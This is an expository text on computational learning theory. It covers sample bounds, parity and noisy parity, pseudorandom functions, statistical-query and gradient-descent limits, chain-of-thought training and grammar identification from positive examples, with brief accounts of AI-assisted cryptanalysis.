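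A learner that prefers short rules can need far fewer examples. Suppose a club's admission rule can require each of 1,000 yes-or-no attributes to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. There are 3^1000 such rules, so for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the finite-class bound is 22,065 examples. But only about 1.3 billion of the rules use three conditions or fewer. If the true rule is one of these, a learner that outputs the shortest consistent rule needs only 513 examples, even if it doesn't know in advance that the rule is short.

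Blumer and colleagues had introduced the general result two years earlier in *Occam's razor* (1987). Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter, also titled *Occam's Razor*, defines an Occam algorithm as one that, from m examples, outputs a consistent hypothesis at most

(n · s)^β · m^α bits long,

where n is the size of an input, s is the length of the shortest description of the target, and α and β are constants with α below 1. There are about 2 to the power of that many hypotheses it could output, and the logarithm of this number goes into the finite-class bound in place of ln|H|. Because m^α grows more slowly than m, the inequality holds once m is large enough. An algorithm that compresses its data in this way is therefore a PAC learner.

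The condition does not require the shortest hypothesis, which is often computationally hard to find. For the club, a simple greedy method finds a rule that is longer than the shortest by at most a logarithmic factor, and the number of examples it needs still grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes.

A lookup table fits the data perfectly but never satisfies the condition. It uses n + 1 bits per example, so its length grows as fast as the data.

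These results hold because there are few short descriptions. A thousand convoluted rules, written down before the data came in, would get the same guarantee as a thousand simple ones, so the results don't prove that simple theories are more likely to be true. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* also stresses how constrained the setting is, with noiseless examples drawn independently from a single distribution.

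### Noisy evidence

So far, one wrong prediction has been enough to eliminate a candidate, but this doesn't work when outcomes are random. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time can each land either way, so no single flip eliminates either, and the learner has to accumulate evidence over many flips.

Suppose a learner knows that a coin is one of these two. It can make two kinds of error, taking the 70% coin for the 80% one or the reverse, and *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) treats them as separate requirements. Let each have a probability of 10%. After n flips, the share of heads is roughly bell-shaped around the coin's true bias p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.458/√n for the 70% coin and 0.4/√n for the 80% coin. A bell curve has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations above its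 mean, and another 10% equally far below. The learner therefore needs a cut-off that is 1.28 standard deviations above 0.7 and also 1.28 standard deviations below 0.8, which is possible when

1.28 · (0.458 + 0.4)/√n = 0.8 − 0.7.

This gives √n ≈ 11 and n ≈ 121, with the cut-off at about 75.3% heads. Treutlein and colleagues got 122. The exact number depends slightly on how one accounts for heads coming in whole numbers.

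The number of flips needed, n, grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two biases, so a smaller gap requires many more flips. Telling 70% from 75% takes about 522. Demanding more confidence has a smaller effect, as lowering both error rates from 10% to 1% raises the original 121 flips to 399.

A learner that doesn't know the two options needs more data again. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, gives

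Pr[ |share of heads − p| > t ] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

for any p. To estimate an unknown bias to within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence, 600 flips are therefore enough.

The same inequality extends the finite-class bound to data that no candidate fits perfectly, perhaps because some documents contain mistakes. The learner then looks for a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best in the class, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that

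m ≥ 2 · ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

examples are enough. For the four million functions ax + b, this comes to 16,401 instead of 397. The ε² appears for the same reason as in the coin calculation, since the learner must compare two error rates and can't simply discard whatever has failed once. When the best candidate is nearly perfect, the true cost lies much closer to the noiseless one. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) constructs a learner that, up to constant factors, achieves the best possible rate at every level of the smallest achievable error.

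### Parity by elimination

A parity function reports whether the sum of certain chosen bits is odd or even. Suppose three bits are hidden, and three documents each report the parity of some of them:

X₁ + X₂ = 1
X₂ + X₃ = 0
X₁ + X₂ + X₃ = 1

All sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. No document gives the value of any single bit. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives X₃ = 0. The second then gives X₂ = 0, and the first gives X₁ = 1. Without the third document, both 100 and 011 would fit. Each new equation that doesn't follow from the earlier ones halves the number of candidates, here from eight to four to two to one.

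This method is Gaussian elimination, and it works for any number of bits. It also works when we can see the bits but don't know which ones are in the sum. If sᵢ is 1 when bit i is in the sum and 0 when it isn't, each labelled example gives an equation in the unknown sᵢ. Servedio uses this to show that parity functions are efficiently PAC learnable. For 100 unknowns, elimination takes about a million steps, while trying every possible string would take 2^100.

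At least n equations are necessary for n unknown bits, because each one can do no better than halve the 2ⁿ candidates. Random equations need only slightly more. Suppose a fair coin decides, for each bit, whether an equation includes it. Now take any wrong candidate and a position where it differs from the truth. Whatever the equation does with the other bits, exactly one of the two choices for this position exposes the error, so each equation exposes the candidate with probability 1/2. The candidate survives n + k equations with probability 2^−(n+k). There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is less than

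2ⁿ · 2^−(n+k) = 2^−k.

Seven extra equations reduce the risk of more than one answer to below 1%, whether there are ten hidden bits or ten thousand. With no extra equations, the answer is unique only about 29% of the time when the number of hidden bits is fairly large.

This all depends on the reported parities being correct. If even a small share are wrong, elimination fails and the problem seems to become computationally hard, although the number of examples needed stays modest.

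### Questions of another form

A PAC guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio compares a learner facing a different distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

The functions ax + b show that the guarantee may not carry over at all to inputs the learner hasn't seen. Suppose x is 0 in 96% of cases, and in every example the learner has seen. The learner knows b and guesses a, so it is right on at least 96% of new cases, which meets the standard for ε = 0.05. But if all 2,001 slopes are equally likely, it has a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting f(7) right. It also can't tell whether the function rises or falls.

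With random parity equations, a candidate that is approximately right must be exactly right, because every wrong string gets about half of all the equations wrong. We can therefore use that candidate to answer any question about the hidden bits.

A PAC bound could guarantee accurate distances between City 50337 and new cities drawn from the same source as those in the distance documents. It would not cover what people in City 50337 eat, because the documents contain no examples of that question.

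## Which functions stay hidden even when the data determine them?

AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles 128-bit blocks using a secret key, which is often also 128 bits long. Two examples, each a block and its scrambled version, almost certainly determine a key of that length. But no known learner can find the key much faster than by trying all 2^128 possibilities, which would take about 11 trillion years on a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second.

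### Functions that look random

In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a precise definition of functions that hide their key in this way. A family of functions has one member F_k for each n-bit key k, and anyone with the key can compute F_k quickly. A testing program submits inputs of its choice and reads the outputs of either F_k for a random key or a truly random function, whose output for each new input comes from fresh coin flips, without being told which. The family is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time program can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n.

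They also showed how to build such a family from a generator G that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. Each function first applies G to its key, then keeps the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It applies G to that half, uses the second input bit to choose again, and repeats this for each remaining input bit. The last half it keeps is the output. A single n-bit key fixes the outputs for all 2ⁿ inputs.

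No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose F_k outputs a single bit, and an efficient learner could predict its output for a new input with 60% accuracy after seeing the outputs for inputs the learner had chosen. A tester could run this learner on the sealed box and check its prediction. The prediction would be right 60% of the time if the box held F_k, but only 50% of the time if it held a truly random function, because that function's output for each input is independent of the others. The tester could then tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

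With 2^128 possible keys, 1,867 random examples are enough under the finite-class bound for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so the number of examples isn't the obstacle. But the bound assumes that the learner can find a key consistent with all of them.

### A generator with few possible seeds

Data can also look random when the hidden value behind them has only a few possibilities, and a search can then find that value. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve depends on a 160-bit number called a seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explaining its origin. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes the best earlier lead, a recollection by the NSA's Jerry Solinas that the seeds came from hashing a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise.

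In October 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to find the real source of the seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that a program passed the current time, in seconds, to a standard random number generator called drand48, then drew 20 bytes at a time and tried each group as a seed until one gave a valid curve. For the widely used curve P-256, the time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a new program that reproduced the seeds.

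The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even with 10,000 candidates for each second, a searcher has only about 630 billion strings to compare with the published seeds, which an ordinary computer can do in a day or so. A false match is practically impossible because there are 2^160 possible seeds. The earlier searchers used the wrong hypothesis class, English sentences, and could not have found a timestamp however many they tried.

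The small number of possibilities also makes a backdoor much less plausible. If the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The hypothetical attack that worried some cryptographers needed 70 bits. But part of the procedure is still unexplained, because Valsorda's program accepts about twice as many seeds as appear in the standard.

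### Learners that see only averages

The claim that no efficient learner can learn pseudorandom functions depends on an unproved assumption. For a more restricted type of learner, a limit can be proved without such an assumption. Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to study learning from noisy data. A statistical query learner names a property of labelled examples and a tolerance τ, and receives the share of examples with that property, accurate to within τ. It never sees an individual example. Roughly 1/τ² examples are enough to estimate the answer.

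This kind of learner fails on parity functions. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and each label is odd or even according to the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the bits. The learner might ask how often the first two bits are both 1 and the label is odd. The answer is exactly 1/8 for every parity function except the four that use no bits beyond the first two. So unless the hidden function is one of those four, the answer gives the learner almost no information.

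The same thing happens with any query.

1. Let σ_s(x) be +1 if the bits of x in the subset s have an even sum, and −1 if they have an odd sum. For two different subsets s and t, the product σ_s(x)σ_t(x) depends only on the bits that belong to one subset and not the other. It is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the two parity functions are uncorrelated.
2. Let Q(x, label) be 1 if an example has the property in the query, and 0 otherwise. Write A(x) for the average of Q(x, even) and Q(x, odd), and B(x) for half their difference. The true answer is then E[A] + E[B·σ_s], where E stands for the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset.
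3. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of E[B·σ_s], added up over all 2ⁿ subsets, come to E[B²], which is at most 1/4. So no more than 1/(4τ²) subsets can shift the answer by more than τ. For all the others, E[A] is an acceptable reply.

With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most 250,000 of the 2^100 subsets, so the learner may need more than 10^24 queries. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit on noiseless data because it adds individual examples together, which a statistical query learner cannot do.

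### Parity with noise

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show why elimination fails when some labels are wrong. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

With 10% of labels wrong, a sum of 50 labels is correct only 50.0007% of the time. Elimination on 100 bits combines about 50 examples, so its results are close to random guesses.

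Blum and colleagues found a way to combine far fewer examples by starting with many more of them. For 100 bits it could work like this:

1. Collect about five million examples and divide each input into five blocks of 20 bits.
2. Group the inputs by their last block. In each group, add one input to all the others, modulo 2, and do the same with their labels. The last blocks cancel. This step uses up at most 2^20 examples, or about a million.
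3. Repeat for the fourth, third and second blocks. About a million inputs remain, each the sum of 16 original ones, and they are zero everywhere outside the first block.
4. Look for the input that consists of a 1 followed by 99 zeros, which turns up about 63% of the time. Its label shows whether the first bit is in the hidden subset, and is correct with probability 51.4%.
5. Start again with new examples, and take a majority vote.

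Determining the first bit with 99.9% confidence takes about 12,000 votes, which requires roughly 100 billion examples. The learner then finds the other bits by shifting the inputs one position at a time. A learner that instead tests every subset needs only a few hundred examples, but may have to check 10^30 subsets.

In general, the algorithm's running time and the number of examples it needs are both 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than exponential. That is still enough to show that noise tolerance doesn't require statistical queries, because when the hidden subset lies within the first log n · log log n bits, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and no statistical query learner can.

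Noisy parity would be easy for a learner that could choose its own inputs. It could take a random input, change one bit and compare the two labels. With 10% noise, the comparison correctly shows whether that bit matters 82% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons per bit would be enough. Choosing inputs does not make a pseudorandom function easy to learn.

### What gradient descent can find

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. This direction, the gradient, is an average over a batch of examples, so with large batches gradient descent comes close to a statistical query learner. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use a bound that makes the connection exact. If the possible targets are uncorrelated and there are |H| of them, the variance of the gradient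 from one target to another is at most

G² / |H|,

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. If the hidden subset contains 50 of 100 bits, there are about 10^29 possible targets. The gradient is then almost the same for all of them, and a tiny error in computing it can hide the difference.

A small subset leaves fewer possible targets and gives a stronger signal. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to learn the parity of k hidden bits out of n. About k log n examples determine the subset, but a statistical query learner needs on the order of n^k queries. They tested 15 configurations of small networks on inputs of up to 30 bits, with two to four bits in the subset. Every configuration could reach perfect accuracy, in a number of steps that grew like n^O(k). Accuracy stayed at chance for most of the training,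 then rose suddenly.

Barak and colleagues found evidence that this is not a lucky hit after a random search. In a million repeated runs, none succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the search were random. Their explanation starts from a single neuron with all its weights equal. For a bit in the subset, the gradient measures the correlation between a majority vote of all the bits and the parity of the other k − 1 bits in the subset. For a bit outside the subset, the parity covers k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the parity of fewer bits, so the weights on the subset's bits change slightly more. The difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. With 50 bits, that is about 2,500 examples for a subset of three, but 2 × 10^15 for a subset of ten.

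The theorem for standard two-layer networks requires batches of about n^k examples, although even a batch size of one worked in the experiments. The scaling got worse when n was larger than in the main tests.

### Staircases and leaps

Two functions of the same hidden bits can differ greatly in difficulty. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄,

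where each z is an unknown input coordinate equal to +1 or −1. The product of four coordinates is a parity function, and no smaller set of coordinates gives any clue to it. In the longer function, z₁ alone correlates with the output, so a network can find it first. Once it has z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and so on up the staircase.

The leap complexity of a function measures its largest step. Write the function as a sum of products, put them in the most favourable order, and count how many new coordinates each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the products introduce one, two and four new coordinates, so the leap is 4. If a function depends on a fixed number of d input coordinates, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network needs a training time of about

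d^max(leap, 2),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With a thousand input coordinates, that is a million for the staircase and a trillion for the single product, before constants. They prove a version of this only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and for two-layer networks trained in a simplified way. In an experiment with 100 coordinates and leaps of up to five, the error fell in stages, as the conjecture predicts.

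A latent can therefore be much faster to learn when the data contain other information about it. For a product of 2k coordinates, training takes about d^(2k−1) steps, but adding the product of the first k coordinates to the output reduces this to about d^(k−1). The extra term doesn't change which coordinates are relevant, but it lets the network find them in two stages.

### The globality barrier

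Leap complexity applies to inputs whose coordinates are independent, but those of most text are not. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for transformers that works with any distribution. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the number of times each token occurs, gives more than a negligible amount of information about the answer.

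Their main example can be pictured as a bus network. A town has 14 stops, either on one circular line or on two separate circles of seven. The input lists every link between neighbouring stops in a jumbled order, and the task is to tell whether a bus can get from one given stop to another. Any six links look the same in either case, so the globality degree is at least seven. The researchers trained transformers on this task from scratch, and one with 10 million parameters failed to learn it with circles of seven or more stops, even after 100,000 steps with 512 new examples each. For models with up to 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed also rose steeply as the circles grew.

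A transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps on random networks of 24 stops and 24 links. But it seemed to use shortcuts, such as the number of links at each stop, and had not learned to follow a route.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved one direction of the conjecture for one task, a variant with either one large circle or three small ones, under assumptions about how the transformer is initialized and trained. The conjecture doesn't cover pretrained language models, which may already be able to follow a chain of links.

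### When small batches escape the limit

Averaging makes gradient descent resemble a statistical query learner, but the average over a small batch can still reveal individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows when this happens. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the precision of the gradient.

| Batch size | What gradient descent can do |
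|---|---|
| b < 1/(8ρ) | Simulate any learner that uses individual examples |
| b well above log(n)/ρ² | No more than a statistical query learner |

Between these two ranges, the answer is unknown. One example changes an average over b examples by about 1/b, so its effect remains visible if rounding errors are smaller than that. With a precision of 2^−10, any batch of fewer than 128 examples is small enough. Each extra bit of precision doubles this limit.

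In principle, gradient descent can learn a noiseless parity function over any number of bits in polynomial time. However, the proof uses a specially designed network whose weights store the examples and whose connections carry out an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination. There is no reason to expect an ordinary network with random starting weights to do this. The results on leap complexity and globality are about ordinary networks. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, the number of steps still grew like n^O(k) when the batches were small.

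Reusing examples might also help. Barak and colleagues found that networks could learn sparse parities from far fewer than n^k examples by training on them repeatedly. These networks first memorised the examples and only later began to predict new ones correctly.

### Turning a hard function into easy steps

A hard function can become easy if the training examples include the steps that lead to the answer. Theorists call such a record a trace. For the parity of k hidden bits, a trace might give the running result after each relevant bit:

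y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, and so on.

Each entry depends on only two earlier values, so the globality degree falls from k to 2.

Kim and Suzuki prove how much this helps a one-layer transformer. They combine the k hidden bits in rounds, as in a knockout tournament. The first round gives the parity of each pair, each later round combines the previous results in pairs, and the last result is the answer. If the hidden subset contains 32 of 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets. But each first-round result is the parity of one of only 2,016 possible pairs, and the correct pair stands out because its parity matches the recorded value in every example.

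With d input bits and somewhat more than d² examples, a transformer can learn any such parity function in a single gradient step if it receives the correct earlier values when it learns each later one. If it must use its own earlier values instead, log₂ k steps are enough, as long as a filter blocks further steps until the earlier ones give meaningful results. Without traces, no polynomial number of steps is guaranteed to work when k grows in proportion to d and the gradients contain small, unfavourable errors.

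The researchers tested this with 32 hidden bits out of 64 and 100,000 examples. A transformer trained only on the final answers never did better than chance. Another, trained on traces but using its own earlier values without a filter, also failed because its errors accumulated. Both methods covered by the theorems succeeded.

Whoever writes such traces must already know which bits matter, so the traces reveal much of the latent. Letting a model write intermediate text without showing it what to write is not enough in general. Abbe and colleagues extend their theorem about circles to this case and show that the barrier remains.

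The form of the trace also affects what the model learns. In a task with 24 stops, a transformer trained on six-step routes failed on twelve-step routes, even though its traces listed every stop. The transformer could handle the longer routes once each step depended only on the question and the previous stop.

### Learning the steps from final answers

Many developers now train language models by rewarding correct final answers and leaving the chain of thought unsupervised. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove when this can work for a simple task. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in jumbled order, and names a starting point. The model must give the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write down other points first, but is rewarded only if it ends at the correct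 one.

If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the chain link by link, in time proportional to n². It can then solve examples that start anywhere on the chain. The proof also assumes that the training data has no examples of medium difficulty, but the experiments suggest this condition is unnecessary. If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

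This happens because an untrained model has a slight bias toward moving forward but sometimes jumps to another part of the list. If it starts two steps from the end, it has a fair chance of arriving before it jumps, so moving forward noticeably increases the reward. On a long route, it will almost certainly jump along the way, and after that it is equally likely to finish on either chain. A slightly stronger forward bias therefore barely changes the reward.

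The theorems cover a one-layer transformer that has simplified attention, is trained with exact gradients, and starts with that slight preference for moving forward. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic problems in which variables depend on one another, and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
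|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on very easy problems also failed. So a model can learn the steps from final answers alone if the data contain a suitable range of difficulty and the model already has some tendency to take the right steps. In the circle task, by contrast, every example requires a long route.

### Which limits depend on unproved assumptions

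The limit on statistical query learners is a theorem that needs no assumption about what computers can do efficiently. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Under the same kind of assumption, even simple automata are hard to learn.

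Showing that noisy parity is hard to learn requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Barak and colleagues credit Michael Alekhnovich (2003) with the conjecture that learning the parity of k hidden bits out of n takes n^Ω(k) steps, even with very little noise. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this conjecture. If no efficient learner can learn noisy parity, then one-way functions exist, but they could still exist if someone found a fast algorithm for noisy parity.

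To prove that the chain task requires intermediate steps, Ran-Milo and colleagues rely on a different assumption, that the classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ consists of functions that shallow circuits can compute, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer immediately can compute only functions in this class. The chain task is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Researchers widely believe the assumption, but it is also unproved. Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorems about training don't depend on it.

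Researchers have begun using AI models to test cryptographic assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use when Anthropic announced them in July 2026, and neither targeted noisy parity. Results like these are a reason to be less confident in particular schemes, especially new ones, but they don't refute the general assumption that at least one one-way function exists.

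## Which grammars can be recovered from example sentences?

A learner of parity functions sees labeled examples of both odd and even inputs, but someone who learns a language from text sees only sentences that belong to it. Without examples of sentences outside the language, a grammar can be impossible to recover, even with unlimited text and computing power.

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over some alphabet, and a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates those strings. If the letters stand for words, the strings are sentences. This section discusses three classes of languages, each of which includes the one before it.

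- A finite language has finitely many strings, such as {ab, ba}.
- A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise. This is a machine that reads a string from left to right and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. One example consists of ab, abab, ababab and so on, where the machine only has to remember which letter should come next.
- A context-free language can also have nested structure. The rules S → ab and S → aSb generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, or aⁿbⁿ for short. No finite automaton recognises this language, because it would have to count the a's and would run out of states.

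### Gold's theorem

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a class of languages in the limit from positive examples alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The teacher may repeat strings any number of times.

In the simplest case, the candidate languages are all the finite sets of strings of a's, plus the infinite language A = {a, aa, aaa, …}.

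1. It reveals the string a again and again. This would be a complete presentation of {a}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {a}.
2. Once the learner has guessed {a}, the teacher reveals aa again and again. Everything so far fits {a, aa}, so the learner must eventually guess that.
3. The teacher then moves on to aaa, and continues in the same way.

If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, it has failed to learn a finite language. If it makes every expected guess, the teacher eventually reveals each string in A, but the learner guesses a finite language infinitely often and so never settles on A.

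No learner can identify all regular languages, or all context-free ones, from positive examples, because both classes include every finite language and some infinite ones. A learner that always guesses exactly the strings it has seen will identify every finite language, but no infinite one. If a learner instead guesses an infinite language A when the language is really a finite subset of A, no example will ever contradict the guess. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner may still be able to produce correct new sentences without identifying the language.

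Parents seldom correct their children's grammar, and according to Johnson (2004), many cognitive scientists have treated Gold's theorem as a precise form of the argument that children must have innate knowledge specific to language. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that something must restrict either the languages a child considers or the data the child receives. It doesn't show that the restriction is innate or specific to language.

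### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Angluin found the exact condition for identification from positive examples, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state in a compact form. A class is identifiable if and only if every language L in it has a finite set T of strings from L such that no language L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

T is called a tell-tale set for L. Once every sentence in T has appeared, the learner can guess L without the risk that the true language is a smaller candidate contained in L.

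Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, give an example in which integers stand for strings. For each integer i, let one language contain every integer except i. None of these languages contains another, so any single number in a language is a tell-tale set for it, and the class is identifiable. Now add the language of all integers. For any finite set T, there is an integer i outside T, and the language that lacks only i contains T and is a proper subset of the new language. The new language therefore has no tell-tale set, and adding it makes the class unidentifiable even though the class contains no finite languages.

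Tell-tale sets are necessary for identification. If a learner identifies L, there must be some finite sequence of strings from L after which no further strings from L change its guess. Otherwise, a teacher could present all of L and, after each string, insert others from L that make the learner change its guess, so the learner would never settle. The strings in that finite sequence form a tell-tale set. If a smaller language within L also belonged to the class and contained them all, the teacher could present the same sequence followed by the rest of the smaller language, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing L.

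Tell-tale sets are also sufficient for learning. Given a numbered list of candidates and their tell-tale sets, the learner guesses the first candidate that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. A wrong candidate earlier in the list than the true language can't remain the guess forever. Either it lacks some string of the true language, which will eventually appear, or it is larger than the true language, in which case its tell-tale set includes a string that will never appear.

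### Finding the tell-tale set

A tell-tale set can exist even if no program can find it. If the learner has to be a program, there must also be a procedure that lists the strings in each tell-tale set. This procedure doesn't have to indicate when a list is complete (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*). The learner works with the strings listed so far and withdraws its guess if the procedure lists a string that hasn't yet appeared in the examples.

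If the procedure indicates when each list is complete, the learner can also be conservative, meaning it never drops a guess that still fits the data. A conservative learner that succeeds never guesses a language that strictly contains the true one, because no positive example would make it drop that guess.

Some identifiable classes have no conservative learner. Lange and colleagues give an example based on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. For each program k, the class contains the infinite language of strings with k a's followed by any number of b's. If program k stops after t steps when run on its own number, the class also contains finite versions of this language, the largest of which has at most t b's. An ordinary learner can guess the infinite language, run program k in the background, and switch to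 a finite language if the program stops. A conservative learner couldn't switch, so before guessing the infinite language it would have to wait until it had seen more than t b's or could be sure that the program never stops. It could therefore be used to solve the halting problem.

If the tell-tale sets exist but no program can list them, a program can still succeed in a weaker sense. After some point all its guesses describe the right language, but it may keep switching between different descriptions of it.

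### Patterns and reversible languages

Angluin's pattern languages are identifiable because each string belongs to only finitely many of them. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, and its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same string wherever that variable occurs. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, the string 01 fits only five patterns: 01, 0x, x1, xy and x. A pattern is never longer than a string that fits it, so each string fits only finitely many patterns.

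This property, called finite thickness, guarantees that every language L in the class has a tell-tale set. For any string w in L, only finitely many languages in the class contain w and are proper subsets of L. Each of them lacks some string of L. One missing string from each, together with w, forms a tell-tale set for L. For example, the strings 00 and 01 form a tell-tale set for the language of the pattern 0x.

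The argument fails if variables can be empty. The string 01 then fits the patterns 01xx, 01xxx, 01xxxx and so on, which all generate different languages. According to Lange and colleagues, it was unknown for many years whether these larger pattern languages are identifiable, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that they are not identifiable for several alphabet sizes.

For a second class, Angluin (1982), in *Inference of reversible languages*, assumed that the beginnings of sentences are interchangeable under certain conditions. In a zero-reversible language, if two beginnings share one possible ending, they share all of them. Berwick and Pilato (1987), in *Learning Syntax by Automata Induction*, illustrate this with three sentences:

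- Mary bakes cakes.
- John bakes cakes.
- Mary eats pies.

In some languages, any two sentence beginnings that share one ending share all their endings. If a sample from such a language contains "Mary bakes cakes", "John bakes cakes" and "Mary eats pies", then "John eats pies" must also be a sentence. Angluin's algorithm finds the smallest language of this type that contains the sample, in time that grows at most as the cube of the sample's size.

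The assumption can also lead to absurd results. Suppose the learner then sees "Mary bakes pies" and "Mary bakes". Both "Mary bakes" and "Mary bakes cakes" are complete sentences, so as beginnings they share the empty ending and must share all others, which makes "Mary bakes cakes cakes pies" a sentence too. The assumption is weaker for k-reversible languages, where two beginnings must share all their endings only if they share one and their last k words are the same. With k = 1, the learner infers only two more sentences from the five, "John bakes pies" and "John bakes".

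The learner has to know k in advance. Every finite language is k-reversible if k is larger than the length of its longest sentence, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify the reversible languages for all values of k together. Berwick and Pilato used the method for two small parts of English: sequences of auxiliary verbs, such as "could have been taking", and the words that come before a noun. They did not think it would be enough for the whole language.

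### Substitution in context-free languages

Clark and Eyraud (2007), in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, apply a similar idea to any part of a sentence. A language is substitutable if any two strings that can appear in one common context can appear in all the same contexts. Suppose a learner sees these sentences:

- The man died.
- The man who is hungry died.
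- The man is hungry.
- The man is ordering dinner.
- Is the man hungry?

In the first two sentences, "the man" and "the man who is hungry" appear in the same context. In the next two, "hungry" and "ordering dinner" do too. Making both substitutions in the last sentence gives "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" Linguists have often used questions of this form to argue for innate grammar, because children form them correctly but hardly ever hear them. Clark and Eyraud trained their program on a few sentences like these examples, none of which was a question of this form. The resulting grammar generated the correct question but not the version that moves the wrong "is".

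The algorithm turns every such class of interchangeable strings into a symbol of the grammar and adds a rule for every way of splitting a string in two. It runs in polynomial time. If the target language is substitutable, the grammars it produces never generate a string outside the language, and a sample with one suitable string for each rule of the target grammar is enough to recover the language. For aⁿcbⁿ, c and acb are enough. Both are in the language, so they are interchangeable, and replacing the c in acb with acb gives aacbb, then aaacbbb, and so on.

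Many simple languages are not substitutable. In aⁿbⁿ, the strings a and aab can both appear between a and bb, since aabb and aaabbb belong to the language, but only a can appear between a and abbb. The finite language {a, aa} is not substitutable either, and the learner would wrongly conclude from its strings that any number of a's is allowed. The exclusion of finite languages like this one is part of why Gold's theorem does not rule out learning the class.

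English is not substitutable either. "Hungry" and "ordering dinner" both fit after "the man is", but people say "the hungry man" and not "the ordering dinner man". Clark and Eyraud's experiment therefore shows only that a learner can acquire one construction without seeing an example of it, not that the method can learn English. They also say that their data were not realistic.

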